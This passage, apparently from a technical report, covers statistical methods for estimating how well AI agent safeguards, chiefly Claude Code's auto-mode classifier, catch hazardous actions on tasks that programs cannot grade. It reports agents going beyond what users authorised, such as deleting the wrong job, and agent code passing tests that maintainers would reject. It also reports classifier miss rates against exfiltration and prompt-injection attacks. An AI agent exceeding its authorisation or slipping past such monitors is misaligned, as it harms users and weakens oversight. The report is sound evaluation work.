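Yu and colleagues note that their adjustment preserves the ranking of models, which is true within each category but not of an overall average. Claude 3 Opus beats Llama 3 8B on the unweighted average, 85.1 to 82.9 percent. When categories are weighted by their share of queries, it loses, 71.1 to 80.2 percent, because it refuses fewer requests for sexual content, by far the most common category.

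The study covers chat prompts, not agents, and Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is a biased sample. The calculation also assumes that benchmark prompts are as hard to refuse as real prompts in the same category, which is again the assumption of equal coverage.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, combine density-ratio weights with a method that reduces the need for expert grading. Experts grade a random part of a benchmark, while an AI judge and other auxiliary signals score all of it. The method uses the auxiliary scores only to reduce random error, so a biased judge does not bias the result. They prove that the deployment-weighted estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, if the density ratio is known and bounded and the model does equally well on similar items in the benchmark and in deployment.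 Their experiments, on eight question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, test only how performance varies with features such as difficulty. They did not test the deployment-weighted estimate empirically, and none of the work involves agents.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) show in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that reweighting can fail when overlap is poor. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and tried to estimate the quality of several chatbot configurations by reweighting the logged answers of one. For the three configurations that really differed from the logged one, the effective sample size was below 1 percent of the actual sample size. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80 percent, but the method still ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

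Landesberg and Narayan attribute this partly to poor overlap. Only 19 to 49 percent of the logged answers were of a type that the other configurations typically produce. The weights were also unreliable, since even an exact copy of the logged configuration had an effective sample size of 26 percent before smoothing. Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated AI judge worked much better and put 94 percent of pairs in the right order.

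These were chatbots, and whole written answers are much harder to match than a few kinds of work. But the effective sample size can mislead in the same way for a safeguard, because it is calculated only from cases in the suite. A developer should therefore also report what share of real hazardous actions falls in strata the suite tests. In the example, that share is 100 percent if the strata are kinds of work, but 37 percent if they also separate gradeable from ungradeable tasks.

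## Check whether safeguards do worse outside gradeable tasks

Reweighting assumes that a safeguard does equally well on gradeable and ungradeable tasks within each kind of work. Without a direct comparison, a developer has to rely on indirect evidence. The most detailed evidence concerns the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode.

### Auto mode's miss rates

Anthropic published two test results in March 2026 and two more in August. For one of the August tests, Apollo Research, an AI safety startup, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work.

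| Test | Hazardous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| March | 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what an employee had authorised | 17% |
| March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands planted in paid testers' sessions | 11% |
| August | Apollo's synthetic attacks | 12%, then 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier |

In the March figures, the classifier very probably missed a larger share of the real actions than of the synthetic attempts, but the difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 24 points. The 17 percent miss rate for real actions is based on only nine misses, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent. The interval for the synthetic attempts is about 4 to 7 percent.

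Some of the 17 percent miss rate results from reducing false alarms. The classifier has two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage re-examines only what the filter flagged. Anthropic reports that the filter alone missed 6.6 percent of the real actions and 1.8 percent of the synthetic ones, but it also blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. Adding the second stage cut these false alarms to 0.4 percent and raised the misses to 17 and 5.7 percent. For real actions, that is an increase of 10.4 percentage points, about as large as the full classifier's 11.3-point gap between real and synthetic actions.

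Anthropic also tuned the first stage on the same real actions it used for the test, so the classifier might miss more on new ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) reports that auto mode missed 81 percent of hazardous actions in a test built from deliberately ambiguous requests.

### How auto mode compares with human approval

In the August experiment, human approval stopped 13.6 percent of the planted commands, while auto mode stopped 89 percent. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode would have allowed. Using both safeguards would therefore have raised coverage by less than one percentage point over auto mode alone.

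The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. For human approval, the number of prompts in a task may matter more than whether a program can grade the result.

Auto mode also did better when Anthropic compared sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions and 6.3 percent of the manually approved ones. The sessions date from May and June 2026 and come from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model rated the harm from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

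This gap is hard to interpret because it covers only flagged sessions. If a blocked action can cause a flag, the auto-mode group will contain more sessions in which nothing bad happened, and its percentage will fall even if auto mode prevents no additional harm. Users also choose their mode, and those who approve actions by hand may be doing different work.

### Why the figures do not isolate gradeability

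The split between synthetic attempts and real actions does not match the split between gradeable and ungradeable tasks. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A test builder could make that task gradeable by naming the job and checking which one was deleted. An agent could also leak data during an ungradeable task, such as negotiating with a supplier.

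The tests differ in at least four other ways:

- **Kind of harm.** Sending secrets to an outsider is almost always wrong, and by August Anthropic had made it a category that the classifier is designed never to approve. Whether deleting a branch is wrong depends on what the user wanted.
- **Unit.** The March tests count actions. The August experiment planted one command per session, and the figures of 2.4 and 6.3 percent count whole sessions.
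- **Difficulty.** The planted commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. Many of the synthetic leaks were disguised, yet the classifier still caught them more often than the real actions, which came from an agent honestly trying to help.
- **Version.** In March, the classifier ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later gave it more information about the code it was protecting, which cut the miss rate on Apollo's attacks by 5 points. That is nearly half the difference between the two March figures.

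All of these tests also involve coding, so they don't measure how safeguards perform on the example's customer messages or finance work. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, so people should start using it for other kinds of work. Anthropic's published data still cover only Claude Code.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs is reassuring for users, but it produced too few hazardous actions to calculate safeguard coverage. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each on three Claude models running auto mode. The attacks hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none of the 720 attempts on any model succeeded. Even without auto mode, only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

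### Unsafe rates in realistic environments

In their census of agent-safety benchmarks, Li and colleagues also found higher rates of unsafe behaviour in more realistic test environments. In OpenAgentSafety, where agents use real tools inside isolated containers, even harmless requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50 to 86 percent of the tasks where it was possible. The rate was 23.9 percent in ToolEmu, which uses an AI model to imitate the tools.

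These two figures exaggerate the contrast because 23.9 percent is the rate for the safest agent ToolEmu tested. The low end of the other range is a fairer comparison, and it is still about twice as high. However, human reviewers confirmed only 68.8 percent of the failures ToolEmu identified, so its true rate was probably lower. The tasks, agents and judges also differed, so this one pair of benchmarks cannot show how much of the difference comes from realism.

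Li and colleagues suggest that agents in simple environments may look safe because they are not capable enough to do damage. If so, low-realism tests will become more misleading as agents improve. Realism is separate from gradeability, however, because a realistic environment can still allow at least some automatic grading. OpenAgentSafety, for example, scores its tasks with a combination of fixed rules and an AI judge.

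More importantly, an unsafe rate does not measure coverage. Realistic work may produce more hazardous actions while the safeguard still stops the same share of them on each type of task. Real coverage could still fall, because more of the hazardous actions would come from tasks where the safeguard does worse. If ungradeable tasks in the example produced twice as many hazardous actions and the safeguard worked as before on every type of task, coverage would drop from 70.0 to 66.4 percent, and the harm rate would rise from 318 to about 579 per 100,000 tasks.

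A second analysis by Li and colleagues is more relevant to the choice of strata. They ranked 12 models by safety on each of four benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the rankings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.10. For example, Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two benchmarks and the safest on AgentDojo. But the rankings within AgentDojo were very similar across banking, travel, workplace messaging and office tasks.

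This suggests that the kind of hazard can matter more than the field of work. The evidence is about the models' own behaviour, and safeguards may follow a different pattern. Still, a developer who sorts tasks only into software, office work, customer messages and finance may be grouping together hazards that the safeguard handles very differently.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

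METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared automatic and human grades on the same coding work. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave 18 tasks from two open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the projects' own tests 38 percent of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its solutions and found none ready to merge into the project. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that those four needed an average of 26 more minutes of work each.

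A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used four of the projects' maintainers as reviewers instead. They reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems without knowing who or what had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers can be stricter than usual in an experiment, so METR also gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR divided the acceptance rate for AI solutions by 0.68. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the automatic pass rate and the maintainers' lower pass rate from 35 to 24 percentage points. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

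Automatic tests can also err in the other direction, by rejecting valid solutions. OpenAI warns that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. This seems to have been rare in METR's study. The maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one of the problems.

The gap may now be smaller, since the newest model in the follow-up was Claude Sonnet 4.5. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) reports that AI fixes to one open-source project went from plainly wrong to roughly right within about a year. But code can still have problems after a maintainer accepts it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 accepted code changes by agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high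 for the agents' changes, so if 10 percent of human changes needed a fix, about 15 percent of agents' changes would.

METR's studies hold the task fixed and change the grader, so they show how much an automated check can miss, but not how agents do on tasks without one. METR raises the second issue only as a caveat to its first study, noting that problems with many tests may be more clearly defined than typical ones. The studies also measure the quality of code, which can often be repaired later, unlike an email that a client has already read. In Barnett's data, the same agent wrote 69.6 percent of the later fixes.

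The studies give developers a reason to check the coverage figure for gradeable tasks, which may already be too high if the grading programs miss some hazardous actions.

### Reasons for a difference in either direction

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It has no information about whether a program could grade the task, so gradeability can affect coverage only through features correlated with it.

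The clearest reason safeguards might do worse on ungradeable tasks is that users may state those requests less precisely. A vague request makes it harder to write the exact rule a checking program needs for which results to accept, and harder to tell what the user has authorised. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined involved a misjudgement about consent, so vagueness could plausibly lower coverage on ungradeable tasks.

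In the example, differences in how clear the instructions are could alone explain the difference in coverage for customer messages. Suppose the safeguard stops 90 percent of hazardous actions when instructions are clear and 50 percent when they are vague, whether or not the task is gradeable. Suppose also that instructions are clear for 75 percent of the hazardous actions in gradeable tasks and 25 percent of those in ungradeable tasks. Coverage is then 80 percent on gradeable tasks and 60 percent on ungradeable ones, as in the example.

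A developer who recorded the clarity of instructions could correct for this. Across all hazardous actions in customer messages, 35 percent would follow clear instructions, so the true coverage would be 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.50, or 64 percent. The overall estimate would fall from 81.5 to 75.5 percent without testing any ungradeable cases. However, the suite must include cases with vague instructions, and with only 25 of them, the standard error of their coverage would be 10 points. The correction also works only if clarity explains the whole difference in coverage.

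Coverage could also be lower because the safeguard lacks information it needs. Before some destructive commands, auto mode now checks whether the user has unsaved work, and before code leaves the machine, it checks whether the destination is public. Such facts are easy to look up in software. In a refund negotiation, whether accepting an offer is harmful may depend on the merchant's last email and how much the user needs the money. Tuning a safeguard on gradeable cases may not help with tasks like this either.

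There are equally plausible reasons to expect the same coverage or better:

- Some safeguards ignore the request altogether. A rule that holds every payment above a certain amount works the same way for a vague request as for a precise one.
- Hazardous actions in ungradeable work may be easier to recognise. A message to a new recipient stands out more than one harmful command in a long series of similar ones.
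- People may pay more attention. A customer message in the example takes 5 tool calls and a software task takes 20, so a person who approves each call would have less time to tire. Claude Code users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 percent of permission prompts. They may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, but the difference suggests that they read plans more carefully.
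- Test suites may contain unusually hard cases. Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Which of these effects is larger probably depends on the safeguard. A classifier that has to infer consent is more likely than a fixed rule to do worse on ungradeable tasks. A developer should therefore not use the 11-point difference between auto mode's two March figures as a general penalty. In the example, applying it to every ungradeable task would lower the estimate by about 7 points, but the true correction is 11.5 points.

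### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

A clean test of gradeability would use the same safeguard version and settings on the same agent's actions, in tasks that a program can grade and tasks that it can't. Both groups would come from the same kind of work and have the same kinds of harm and equally clear instructions. Reviewers would count hazardous actions the same way in both groups, ideally without knowing which group each task belonged to.

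For example, an agent might send a customer list to the wrong supplier while forwarding a monthly stock file, a task that a program can check. Another agent might send the same list to the same supplier while negotiating delivery terms, which a program can't check. If, over many such pairs, the safeguard stopped the first agent more often than the second, something about the ungradeable setting would be responsible for the difference. The tester would also need to compare false alarms on harmless actions, because a safeguard can reach equal coverage on ungradeable tasks by blocking far more actions there, whether harmful or not.

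Such a test would help a developer understand the safeguard, but it would not give the number that the inflation formula needs. If ungradeable requests are vaguer, matching the two groups on clarity removes part of the difference that users experience. To estimate coverage in real use, the developer should keep the safeguard, agent and counting rules the same but use hazardous actions as they occur in each group, without matching them on harm or clarity.

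Smaller differences take more cases to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the example's gap between 80 and 60 percent in customer messages, a developer would need about 82 hazardous actions from each group. Detecting the gap between 95 and 90 percent in software would take about 435 from each. The 52 real actions in Anthropic's March test would be too few for either comparison, even if they all came from ungradeable tasks.

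## Put limits on coverage where nothing was graded

In the example, 62.8 percent of hazardous actions occur in ungradeable tasks, for which the suite has no results. Reweighting assumes that the safeguard does as well on these tasks as on gradeable tasks of the same kind. An analyst who doubts this can still calculate upper and lower bounds on real coverage.

Economists call this partial identification. The economist Charles Manski began its formal study in 1989. The analyst first reports the range that the data allow under weak assumptions, then shows how far stronger assumptions narrow it, as Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. A larger suite would not shrink the range, because it would still contain no ungradeable tasks.

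### The range without assumptions

The calculation starts by separating the hazardous actions the suite can represent from those it can't. The numbers are per 100,000 real tasks.

| Kind of work | In gradeable tasks | Of these, stopped | In ungradeable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 160 | 152.0 | 40 |
| Office work | 64 | 57.6 | 96 |
| Customer messages | 80 | 64.0 | 320 |
| Finance | 90 | 63.0 | 210 |
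| All work | 394 | 336.6 | 666 |

If the safeguard stopped none of the 666 hazardous actions in ungradeable tasks, real coverage would be 336.6 / 1,060, or 31.8 percent. If it stopped all of them, coverage would be (336.6 + 666) / 1,060, or 94.6 percent. The limits are 62.8 points apart, which is the share of hazardous actions that fell in ungradeable tasks.

Sorting tasks into strata corrects the estimate for gradeable tasks but does not narrow the limits on coverage. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, make the same point about election polls. If a pollster knows nothing about how non-respondents would vote, weighting the respondents by age or education does not narrow the range of possible results.

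"No assumption" refers only to coverage on ungradeable tasks. The limits still depend on the estimated shares of hazardous actions and on the assumption that, in gradeable tasks, suite cases are as easy to stop as real ones. If ungradeable tasks produced twice as many hazardous actions as the analyst estimated, the limits would be 19.5 and 96.7 percent.

### Narrow the range with stated assumptions

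If we assume that, within each stratum, the safeguard does no better on ungradeable tasks than on gradeable ones, the upper limit on its coverage falls to 81.5 percent, or 864 of 1,060 hazardous actions. The best case is then equal coverage on both kinds of task, which reweighting also assumes, so this limit matches the reweighted figure.

For the lower limit, the analyst might assume that the safeguard does at most 30 percentage points worse on ungradeable tasks than on gradeable tasks in the same stratum. The safeguard would then stop up to 0.30 × 666 = 199.8 fewer hazardous actions than the 864, which leaves at least 664.2, or 62.7 percent.

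The example's true coverage of 70.0 percent lies inside both ranges. It is inside the narrower one because the true differences are between 5 and 20 points, which a real analyst would not know. If the safeguard did 40 points worse on ungradeable work in every stratum, true coverage would be 56.4 percent, below the narrower range's lower limit. True coverage can also exceed the upper limit, since a safeguard that leaves routine file edits unreviewed may do better on ungradeable work. Allowing for it to do up to 10 points better would raise the upper limit to 87.6 percent.

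Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which says that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. The evidence on the size of the difference is too limited to establish 30 points, so the number is partly a judgement. White, Carpenter and Horton (2017), in *A mean score method for sensitivity analysis*, deal with a similar unknown in medical trials where some patients' outcomes are missing. They express it as an easily interpreted number so that subject experts can supply it. A developer could ask people who handle customer messages and people who know the safeguard how large they think the difference could be, preferably before they learn which answer would get the product approved.

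Experts can set a different maximum for each stratum, and the choice affects the lower limit much more in some strata than in others. Reducing the maximum for customer messages from 30 to 20 points raises the lower limit by 3.0 points. The same change for software raises it by only 0.4 points, because few of the ungradeable hazards are in software.

AI models may also help narrow the range. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses models' readings of text, such as chat transcripts, to tighten the limits on missing outcomes, such as ratings that customers never left. But agreement between models is not enough by itself. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show that when models' errors may be related, we can't learn anything about the true rate from their yes-or-no labels without further restrictions.

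The limits do not account for sampling error. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) fills in the lowest and highest possible values for missing results, then widens the range at both ends to allow for chance. In the example, each end moves outward by about 1.64 standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96, because the true value cannot be near both ends at once. The narrower range becomes 58.7 to 85.5 percent.

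### How large a difference would change the decision

An analyst who can't defend any particular maximum can work backwards from the decision. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, start from a conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that still support it. Suppose the company will let its agent work without human approval only if coverage is at least 75 percent. The reweighted figure of 81.5 percent passes. The largest average difference between gradeable and ungradeable tasks that the company could tolerate is

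(reweighted coverage − required coverage) / ungradeable share = (81.5 − 75) / 0.628 = 10.4 points

The average is over hazardous actions in ungradeable tasks. To meet the requirement, the safeguard has to stop at least 68.8 percent of those actions, compared with the 79.2 percent assumed in reweighting. The true average difference is 18.4 points, so the safeguard fails. The company would not know this yet, but it would know that its approval depends on the average difference being less than about 10 points.

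The tolerable difference is only 2.4 points if the company requires 80 percent coverage, but 34.2 points if it requires 60 percent. Anyone who accepts 30 points as the maximum difference can therefore accept that coverage is at least 60 percent, apart from sampling error.

The 10.4-point figure is an estimate. Masten and Poirier recommend a one-sided margin because the risk is overstating how large the difference can be while a conclusion still holds. Given the sampling error in the example's reweighted figure, the company could be 95 percent confident only that its conclusion holds for differences up to about 4 points.

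When two assumptions are in doubt, the analyst can look for the combinations of errors in them that would still leave the conclusion standing. The second assumption might be that the grading programs are accurate. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written grading programs, excluded 45 existing tasks with faulty or conflicting checks. In 35 of them, all from Terminal-Bench, the program counted skipped tests as passed. If similar errors made the example's coverage on gradeable tasks 3 points too high in every stratum, the tolerable difference would fall from 10.4 to 5.6 points.

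### Selection models

A selection model tries to estimate the missing part instead of putting limits on it. The economist James Heckman set out the standard version in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979) and applied it to women's labour supply, where researchers see wages only for women who have jobs. The model has one equation for whether a case enters the data and another for its outcome, and allows unobserved influences on the two to be correlated. In its basic form,

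average outcome of included cases = average outcome of all similar cases + r × s × m

Here r is the correlation between the unobserved influences, s is the spread of the unobserved influences on the outcome, and m is a correction that grows as inclusion becomes less likely. If r is zero, reweighting is enough. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a safeguard stops an action, researchers use a related pair of equations.

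To estimate r reliably, the analyst needs a factor that affects inclusion but does not directly affect the outcome. Suppose a developer randomly chose half of its candidate tasks for extra spending on graders. In the unfunded half, 40 percent of hazardous actions occur in tasks that get a grader, and the safeguard stops 90 percent of these. In the funded half, the figures are 60 and 80 percent. Out of every 100 hazardous actions, the extra spending therefore adds 20 to the graded tasks, and the number stopped in those tasks rises from 36 to 48. This means the safeguard stopped 12 of the added 20, or 60 percent. A selection model extends this downward trend to the 40 percent of actions that still have no grader, and that extrapolation depends on the model's form.

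McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018), in *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, used such factors in a survey of HIV in rural South Africa. Only 45 percent of women agreed to a test, and 27 percent of those tested positive. Filling in the missing results from women's recorded characteristics gave an estimate of 28 percent. Some households had received a food voucher, which raised participation, and some interviewers were better than others at persuading people. Models that used vouchers and interviewers as selection factors gave estimates from 33 to 39 percent. Without the models' assumptions, the range was 12 to 68 percent, including sampling error. The narrower estimates are valid only if vouchers and interviewers affected participation but were otherwise unrelated to HIV status. The survey team had not assigned the vouchers at random.

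Without a suitable selection factor, the model relies on the assumed distribution of the unobserved influences. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, simulated strong hidden selection and checked how often 90 percent intervals contained the truth in the regions with the least data. Intervals from a two-step Heckman model did so 88.9 percent of the time with a selection factor and 40.3 percent without one. Reweighting with the exact inclusion probabilities did about as badly as the model without a selection factor. Howe also fitted the models to public tables of AI benchmark results, where researchers choose which scores to report. No selection factor was available, and 8 of 13 fits gave a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, a sign that the model had failed.

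### Why grader cost is a doubtful factor

For test suites, the obvious candidate is the cost of building a grader, which clearly affects which tasks are included. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for web-search agents, took at least 1,000 hours of work for 130 tasks and their graders, or nearly eight hours per task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, report that a training task with its grader typically costs $200 to $2,000, and occasionally $20,000.

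But cost is probably linked to coverage in other ways. Barber and Denain found that cost varies with a task's domain and complexity, and either could affect how well a safeguard works. In *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates desktop tasks, a task is cheap to grade if an existing program can inspect the relevant part of the application. Otherwise, it needs new inspection code. An application whose state is hard to inspect may also give a safeguard less information about what an action will do. In that case, expensive tasks would have lower coverage for reasons unrelated to selection, and the model's estimate would be wrong.

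Builders also rarely record what a grader would have cost for the tasks they rejected, and no budget is large enough to grade some tasks, such as the refund negotiation. Even a random change in cost would reveal coverage only on tasks that builders were close to accepting or rejecting.

Making graders easier to produce does not solve this problem. *Veritas* (2026) generates grading programs from a task's description and starting state, but it scores them against the official verdicts of existing benchmarks, so its results concern tasks that already had a grader.

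Scheduling accidents might be a better source of variation in which tasks get graded than cost. Although unfinished checks seem unrelated to safety, the ones that led Kaliyev and Maryanskyy to set tasks aside all concerned a web service, so the delay cannot be separated from the kind of work. Randomly assigning tasks to grader builders who work at different speeds would be more convincing.

Such a factor can also narrow the limits without a full selection model. Manski gives an example of three clinicians whose patients' survival rates lie between 40 and 70, 20 and 60, and 50 and 100 percent. If the survival rate is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 50 and 60 percent, where the ranges overlap. A developer could do the same with tasks randomly assigned to three grader builders. If the ranges did not overlap, the assumption of equal coverage would be wrong, sampling error aside.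 *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) shows how to relax such an assumption gradually until it fits the data.

### The objection that wide limits are useless

A range from 31.8 to 94.6 percent looks like a failed estimate, and statisticians have long reacted this way to worst-case limits. William Cochran helped propose worst-case calculations for surveys in 1954 but, according to Manski, later judged the resulting ranges too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also describes worst-case limits as often uninteresting in practice.

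A narrower figure gets its precision from an assumption about the ungraded tasks, not from data. Dominitz and Manski give the example of a 2024 poll of 1,532 US voters. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4 percent preferred Donald Trump, with a sampling margin of 2.5 points. But only about 1.4 percent of the people the pollsters tried to reach had responded. With no assumption about the rest, the estimate is 50.1 percent, give or take 49.3 points. If non-respondents were up to 10 points less favourable to Trump, it is 49.5 percent, give or take 5.1 points. Whether the poll puts Trump ahead or roughly level therefore depends on what the pollster assumes about non-respondents.

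Wide limits can also settle some disputes, even among people who disagree about ungradeable tasks. In the example, the limits rule out any claim that the safeguard stops 95 percent or more, and they show that at least 57 hazardous actions per 100,000 tasks get through. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2020), Manski accepts that researchers have incentives to report exact numbers, but finds the practice defensible only in limited contexts.

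A company still has to decide whether to rely on the safeguard, and it can do so without knowing the exact figure. One rule that Manski recommends, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best choice. Suppose a thorough manual check would stop every hazardous action but cost the company as much as letting 250 through per 100,000 tasks. Under the narrower limits, the safeguard alone lets through between 196 and 396. Relying on it could therefore be worse than the check by the equivalent of up to 146 hazardous actions, while the check could be worse than the safeguard by at most 54, so a company following the rule would choose the check. If it had used only the reweighted figure, which implies 196, it would have chosen the safeguard.

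### A reporting format

A developer can report every figure in one table, next to the assumption it relies on. The ranges in the third column allow for sampling error at the 95 percent level but not for errors in the estimated shares of hazardous actions.

| Figure | Coverage | With sampling error | Get through per 100,000 tasks | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 91.5% | 89.8–93.2% | 90 | Real hazardous actions are as easy to stop, on average, as those in the suite |
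| Reweighted | 81.5% | 76.8–86.2% | 196 | Within each stratum, coverage is equal on gradeable and ungradeable tasks |
| Widest limits | 31.8–94.6% | 30.7–95.7% | 57–723 | None about ungradeable tasks |
| Narrower limits | 62.7–81.5% | 58.7–85.5% | 196–396 | Within each stratum, coverage on ungradeable tasks is no higher and at most 30 points lower |

All rows except the first also assume that the suite represents gradeable tasks correctly within each stratum. Below the table, the developer should state the required coverage (here 75 percent) and the difference that would bring coverage below it (here 10.4 points), and explain where the 30-point maximum came from.

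If a contract or dashboard has room for only one number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the limits, because it minimizes the worst-case bias. The midpoint of the narrower limits is 72.1 percent, which could be wrong by up to 9.4 percentage points, not counting sampling error. The developer should print that margin next to the midpoint. Grading even a small random sample of the ungradeable tasks would replace part of the assumption with data.

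## Sample and grade the tasks that were left out

People can often judge tasks whose outcomes a program can't check. A developer with access to logs can draw real tasks at random, have reviewers look for hazardous actions in the ungradeable ones, and count how many of those actions the safeguard stopped. In the example, about 200 hazardous actions from ungradeable tasks are enough to replace the assumed maximum difference of 30 points with a measured one.

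### Draw the sample from real tasks

The sample should come from the target population's logs and use the same strata as the rest of the estimate. As with the hazard rates, reviewers count both the actions the safeguard stopped and those it missed.

Every task also needs a known, nonzero chance of selection. Complaints and incident reports don't meet this condition, because nobody knows what share of hazardous actions leads to a complaint. If the chances are known, the developer can sample some strata more heavily and weight the results to match real use, as Ulichney and Coston did with hospital patients. If reviewers read 1 in 20 finance tasks, each hazardous action they find there counts 20 times. Statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson weighting. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses it to estimate a model's average performance from a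 sample that favours questions on which a stand-in model gives inconsistent answers.

Hazardous actions are rare, so reviewers have to read many tasks to find them. The example has 666 hazardous actions in ungradeable tasks per 100,000 tasks of all kinds. Finding 200 of them by simple random sampling would mean reading about 30,000 tasks, or 1,500 hours of work at three minutes per task. Labelling tasks for gradeability first would reduce this to about 15,000 tasks if half of all tasks were ungradeable.

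### Divide the sample among the strata

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the population. For 200 hazardous actions in ungradeable tasks, that means 12 from software, 29 from office work, 96 from customer messages and 63 from finance. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, takes more cases from strata where outcomes vary more:

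number of cases ∝ stratum's size × standard deviation of its outcomes

For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation is √(c(1 − c)), which is largest when the safeguard stops half of the hazardous actions. If some strata take more work to sample, the developer can also divide each stratum's share of the sample by the square root of the work per case. This adjustment matters here because reviewers have to read about 1,250 software tasks to find one hazardous action in ungradeable work, but only about 48 finance tasks.

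| Kind of work | Proportional | Neyman | Neyman with reading costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Office work | 29 | 26 | 17 |
| Customer messages | 96 | 99 | 118 |
| Finance | 63 | 67 | 90 |
| Tasks to read | 30,000 | 24,800 | 17,700 |
| Standard error | 2.1 points | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |

The standard error measures how much the sample contributes to the uncertainty in overall coverage. Neyman allocation hardly reduces it, because the standard deviations in the four strata range only from 0.30 to 0.50. Accounting for how much reading each case requires gives the same precision with about 40 percent less reading, but it leaves only two software cases, too few to draw conclusions about software separately.

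Neyman allocation also requires the standard deviations, which the developer doesn't know before sampling. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes a way to learn them during sampling. Another option is to guess them from an AI judge's scores, but this can make the estimate less accurate. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how well different sampling plans recovered the known results of datasets that people had already labelled in full. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect of allocating by the judge's confidence ranged from a 49.5 percent reduction in mean squared error to a 71.7 percent increase. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain about one group of answers, so the plan cut that group's sample from 25 to 5, although people had rejected 23 percent of the answers in it.

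Liu and colleagues recommend starting by grouping cases with similar AI scores, sampling from each group in proportion to its size, and averaging only the human labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, also found that disproportionate sampling saved only a limited number of human reviews. With two groups, it reduced the number of reviews by up to 12.9 percent if the AI judge was much more accurate in one group, but by barely 2 percent if the difference was moderate. Proportional sampling is therefore a sensible default unless reviews cost much more in some groups than in others.

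### The estimate in the example

Suppose the reviewers' results match the true coverage in each stratum. The safeguard then stops 60.8 percent of the hazardous actions in ungradeable tasks, or 405 of 666. The suite's results imply that it also stops 336.6 of the 394 in gradeable tasks. Together this gives

(336.6 + 405) / 1,060 = 70.0 percent

Sampling error in the suite contributes 0.7 points to the standard error and the new sample contributes 2.1, for a combined 2.2 points. The 95 percent interval runs from about 66 to 74 percent. The reweighted figure of 81.5 percent met the company's 75 percent requirement, but this interval lies below it, which is good evidence that the safeguard falls short. With only 50 hazardous actions from ungradeable tasks, the interval would be about 62 to 78 percent, and the company still couldn't tell whether the safeguard meets the requirement.

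This interval treats each stratum's share of hazardous actions as known, but in practice the shares are estimates too. A developer who finds 200 hazardous actions in 30,000 tasks can be 95 percent confident only that the long-run average is between about 173 and 230. If the true number in ungradeable tasks were 173, coverage would be 70.8 percent, and if it were 230, coverage would be 69.2 percent. The harm rate would change more, to 283 or 358 per 100,000 tasks instead of 318.

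### Screen first, then review

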